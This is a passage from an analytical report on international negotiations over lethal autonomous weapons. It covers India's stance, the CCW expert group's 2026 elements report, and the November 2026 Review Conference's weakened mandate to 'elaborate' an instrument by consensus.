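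India's disputed borders with China and Pakistan are an obvious possible reason for its reluctance to accept limits on autonomous weapons. India and Pakistan both used drones on a large scale in their four-day conflict in May 2025. India might hesitate to accept limits if it could not verify that China was following them, or if they took effect before its own industry had caught up. Brazil, which chaired the Group in 2022 and 2023, told the First Committee in general terms that states hoping to develop such weapons would rather learn what the weapons can do before accepting restrictions.

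But a dangerous border does not always make a government wary of binding rules. Pakistan, which shares one with India, wants a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and it voted for the whole of the 2023 resolution. Pakistan may expect India, with its larger economy, to gain more from unrestricted competition. If so, concern about military advantage could explain both countries' positions.

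Access to technology is another possible reason. India warned in its 2024 submission against stigmatising technologies that could reduce poverty, especially in developing countries. The same cameras and image-recognition software can guide a crop-spraying drone or an armed one, so export controls aimed at weapons could also affect civilian buyers. India has not said that it expects a treaty on LAWS to have this effect.

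Some Indian writers doubt that a ban would suit the technology. The Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) says an outright ban is probably not possible and recommends guidelines for responsible use. In *India, Autonomous Weapons, And The Effects-Based Premise Of International Humanitarian Law*, Arora attributes to India the doctrine that humanitarian law regulates the effects of weapons, not the technology behind them. On this view, a missile and an autonomous drone that cause the same harm should face the same rules.

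These interpretations help explain India's caution, but they explain its change of vote less well, because India had the same neighbours and much the same technological ambitions in 2025 as in 2023.

### The case for consensus and Human Rights Watch's objection

India's record on landmines supports the argument that a modest rule the main military powers accept can achieve more than a strict one they ignore. In 1997 a group of states agreed outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines, and India did not join. It did accept the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which it values for considering the defence needs of countries with long borders. India says it has stopped producing undetectable mines and has made all its anti-personnel mines detectable, as the protocol requires. The protocol still allows India to use mines.

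Consensus may also prevent conflicting rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) describes countries' concern that parallel processes could fragment the debate and make agreement harder. India made the same argument in its submission. If the Assembly produced a strict treaty and the CCW a looser protocol, a manufacturer in a country bound by the treaty might have to refuse India a component that the protocol allowed.

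Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, objects that India and other military powers have used the consensus rule to block progress. A state can do this by asking for more work on definitions year after year. India has repeatedly asked for such work, and it told the Group that negotiations on a binding instrument would have to wait.

India has also taken part in the drafting, which counts somewhat against the charge that it only wants to delay. In the Permanent Mission of India's *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025* (2025), India endorsed the draft's general approach to legal and ethical concerns. It preferred the term "context appropriate human judgement", which in its view includes control, but accepted that the Group had to find wording acceptable to everyone. This evidence is not strong, because a delegation that was only stalling could do the same.

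Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much India itself has blocked, because if Russia refuses to negotiate, India can stay silent and never reveal whether it would have agreed.

India's 2025 vote only partly rebuts Human Rights Watch's complaint. India supported a call to finish the elements with a view to negotiations, so it is no longer fair to say that it opposes every step towards them. But it did so after the Assembly had stopped convening talks in New York, and it still insisted on consensus. Human Rights Watch's complaint is about India's veto in Geneva, which the resolution left intact, so India's conduct in the CCW is better evidence than its vote in New York. CNA's report on the November 2026 review conference gives the United States and Russia only as examples of the opponents, so it does not establish whether India is one of them.

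## The proposal for a binding protocol inside the CCW in November 2026

From 16 to 21 November 2026 the CCW's parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, and most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on LAWS. The plan met the conditions that Russia and India had set for the forum, because the talks would stay in the CCW, include the main military powers and require consensus. A government that had objected to the General Assembly's involvement therefore had little reason to refuse unless it also opposed binding rules.

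### The Group's September report

The negotiations would have built on the report that the Group adopted on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory committee the following week. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the Group had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The resulting set of elements includes a description of the weapons, a restatement of the humanitarian law that applies to them, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The Group did not recommend negotiations, but it recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

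The description of LAWS is provisional. On the Group's last day, in den Bosch explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended, according to a second United Nations transcript. A missile sent after six tanks that a soldier has picked out crossing a bridge would probably fall outside the description, because the soldier has chosen the targets. A missile sent to attack any tanks within ten kilometres falls inside it, because the missile's software selects them. Russia joined the consensus on this description, although it had earlier proposed a narrower category limited to weapons that operate without any involvement of the operator.

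Many states regretted what the final text left out. Brazil told the preparatory committee that every earlier version had referred to the reliability and predictability of the weapons and to the traceability of their use. Ireland regretted the loss of references to ethics and to legal reviews of modified weapons. Norway had wanted a person to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. Under such a rule, a drone sent to destroy radar stations could not switch to trucks without a person's approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the Group had not kept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it said had broad support.

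Austria blamed late changes by "a few delegations" without naming them. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that two diplomatic sources told Reuters the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Diplomats also said that the United States had formally approached at least six governments for support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as "significantly watered down".

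The United States gave the preparatory committee a different explanation, that the Group had needed more time on some subjects, such as when to review a modified weapon. France also listed that subject as one experts still had to discuss. Lack of time explains less well why predictability and traceability were dropped, since both had been in every earlier draft. However, a delegation that never accepted them could have saved its objection for the end.

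Even so, many states supported the elements as a starting point. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. These states had endorsed versions that preceded the final cuts, but Austria, Brazil, Norway and others said afterwards that the weaker text was still a sufficient basis for negotiation.

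### Competing proposals for a new mandate

The Group had completed its mandate, so the conference had to decide what the Group should do next. Governments had very different ideas about how long the work should take and what it should produce.

| Proposal from | Time for the talks | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
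| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair-designate of the committee dealing with LAWS | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not established | A negotiated instrument, binding or not |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding agreement |

The seven-state plan contained no prohibitions and left negotiators to work them out from the September elements (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Schialer published his draft on 23 October. It also aimed for a protocol but allowed an extra year, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the opening day, includes the other two proposals. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch described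 the European one to Reuters.

Reuters found that Russia had not publicly stated its position by the eve of the conference. But in September Russia had told the preparatory committee that the Group "should remain a forum for discussions" and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. In the same statement it welcomed the Group's report and promised to work constructively on a new mandate. Løvold reports that in late October Russia was one of five states to vote against a General Assembly text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The other four were the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

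South Africa agreed with Russia about the forum and warned the preparatory committee against moving the subject outside the Convention. But unlike Russia, it asked for a clear negotiating mandate, arguing that states could hardly justify more deliberation after a decade of it.

Singapore made a better case for going slowly. It called a legally binding instrument the "gold standard" but warned that a premature one would do little if the states most capable of building LAWS did not join. This argument is stronger against a treaty written outside the CCW than against negotiations inside it, where those states could object to any draft.

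### The dispute over observers

Before the parties could discuss these proposals, they had to adopt an agenda. Russia had already blocked the agenda at two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby-traps.

Russia complained about the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted all observer organisations to speak in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. A remark by the European Union about Ukraine could therefore have prevented the Red Cross, another observer, from speaking about autonomous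 weapons.

Ireland said the conditions would give states "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation could take over the president's powers. The United States also opposed the conditions, so it did not side with Russia on this question.

Russia had used the same method before. In November 2024 it agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted observers, so they held their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting was shortened, with no general debate, and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

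On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, kept the work going through informal consultations. Sri Lanka's ambassador, Sumith Dassanayake, broadly supported Schialer's proposal at one of these on 17 November (*Remarks by H.E. Sumith Dassanayake, Ambassador and Permanent Representative of Sri Lanka*, 2026). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

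The quarrel had more to do with Ukraine than with LAWS, and no public evidence shows that Russia started it to stop the protocol. But it took up time in a five-day conference and left outsiders with a less complete record of what each government said.

### How the mandate changed

The fullest account of the last two days comes from Løvold, who writes for a newsletter from Lex International. Lex supports a treaty, and The Express Tribune (2026) describes it as a Geneva-based philanthropic group. Some of Løvold's reporting on what happened in private is secondhand, and he qualifies the main claims about Russia with "reportedly".

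According to Løvold, a clear majority backed Schialer's text early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all of the text's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording that not everyone accepts. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the phrase that the United Nations (2025) quotes from the Group's 2023 mandate. That change would have given the Group much the same task as before. Another suggestion was to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

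On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have specified and codified existing humanitarian law, with further rules "where appropriate". Delegates were unsure what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

During the night, the states that wanted a treaty made a series of concessions. Their proposal for a framework protocol became one for an ordinary protocol, then one for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The next version kept both kinds of provisions but dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer committed anyone to a binding result.

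Russia reportedly still refused to accept the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Russia made the second refusal even though the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". It had also accepted prohibitions in the September report, but those largely restated existing law. In a new mandate, Russia may have read the phrase as a promise of additional rules, which it had publicly rejected two months earlier.

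The news agencies confirm only part of this account. Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", but the AFP report, published by The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), does not name them. The Associated Press story published by CNA attributes the weaker outcome to arms-producing countries such as the United States and Russia. The Reuters report predates the final drafts and confirms only the opening positions and the expected dispute over the European Union. Løvold's claim that Russia was the state that refused the two phrases therefore lacks independent confirmation, but it fits what Russia said openly in September.

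If Løvold is right, Russia's preference for the CCW cannot explain its refusal, because the two o'clock text kept the work in Geneva, required consensus and left the legal form open. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates took this for a tactic, but it may have been true, in which case changing the other words would not have secured Russia's agreement.

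### The result and the 2027 timetable

The conference decided that the Group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. It left the instrument's legal form for a later recommendation. The Group will meet for ten days in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. It also had ten days in each year of the old mandate. Schialer's proposal included fifteen days, and the seven-state plan twenty-five.

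The word "elaborate" also appeared in the Group's 2021 mandate, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked for elements of an instrument. They have now asked for an instrument, which is a more ambitious task than either of the earlier ones.

Neither "elaborate" nor "instrument" rules out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty in 2024. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, which became a binding protocol a year later. But the cybercrime mandate named a convention as the goal, and the one on explosive remnants used the verb "negotiate". The new mandate does neither, so a state that wants a political declaration can argue that the Group doesn't have to produce anything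 more.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". This is an overstatement for the United States, which had proposed five years and a non-binding result but got two years, with the question of whether the result will be binding left open. Russia had wanted the Group to remain a place for discussion but now has to help draft a document. The outcome is closest in substance to the British, French and German proposal, without the word "negotiate". Løvold is right that either country can still prevent the document from becoming binding.

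### India's position

In the preparatory committee in September, India called the elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the conference to endorse them. It asked that the next mandate give the Group enough time to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". It also wanted states to use the Group to compare how they apply the elements and the guiding principles at home. The United States similarly suggested sharing national practice.

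India neither asked for negotiations nor ruled them out. It mentioned "discussions on a specific instrument", which should take account of everyone's security concerns, and again warned against parallel mandates and rules. At the same meeting, Brazil said merely continuing the deliberative mandate was "not an acceptable outcome", so India's request was closer to Russia's than to Brazil's. Le Poidevin also lists India, with Russia and Turkey, among the states that supported the American preference for guidelines over a treaty.

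Turkey was much more explicit than India, saying on the Group's last day that the work should not even be a step towards a legally binding instrument. India's milder wording left it free to accept almost any mandate the others could agree on, provided the Group had time and the talks stayed in the CCW.

No transcript or statement from India's mission has been found to show what India said in November, and neither Løvold's account of the final drafts nor the AFP report mentions India. It joined the consensus on the result, as every party did. India was not one of the five opponents in the October vote, but how it voted is otherwise unknown.

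### Progress or a veto at work

Thöni presented the outcome as the start of work on an international instrument. He told AFP that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may use under regulation. Many treaty supporters had wanted this division between prohibition and regulation. The mandate does not use those words, but it leaves room for the division, and for a protocol if every party agrees to one.

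Campaigners considered that condition more important. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, said consensus had produced "an empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years. Coyle called the result disappointing because the technology was "racing ahead". Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had no clear path to a binding instrument.

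Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ mainly in what they compare the result with. The Group has a more definite task than it had in September, but the majority began the week with a plan for a protocol and gave up the protocol, the negotiations and the reference to prohibitions. The consensus rule did not oblige Russia to offer anything in return, and Løvold reports no Russian concession beyond accepting the final wording.

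The outcome may also encourage states to make rules outside the CCW, which Russia and India both say they want to avoid. Before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, modelled on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Belgium, which wanted a protocol within the Convention, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Løvold now argues that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Doing so would free them from the veto, but Singapore's objection would then apply in full.
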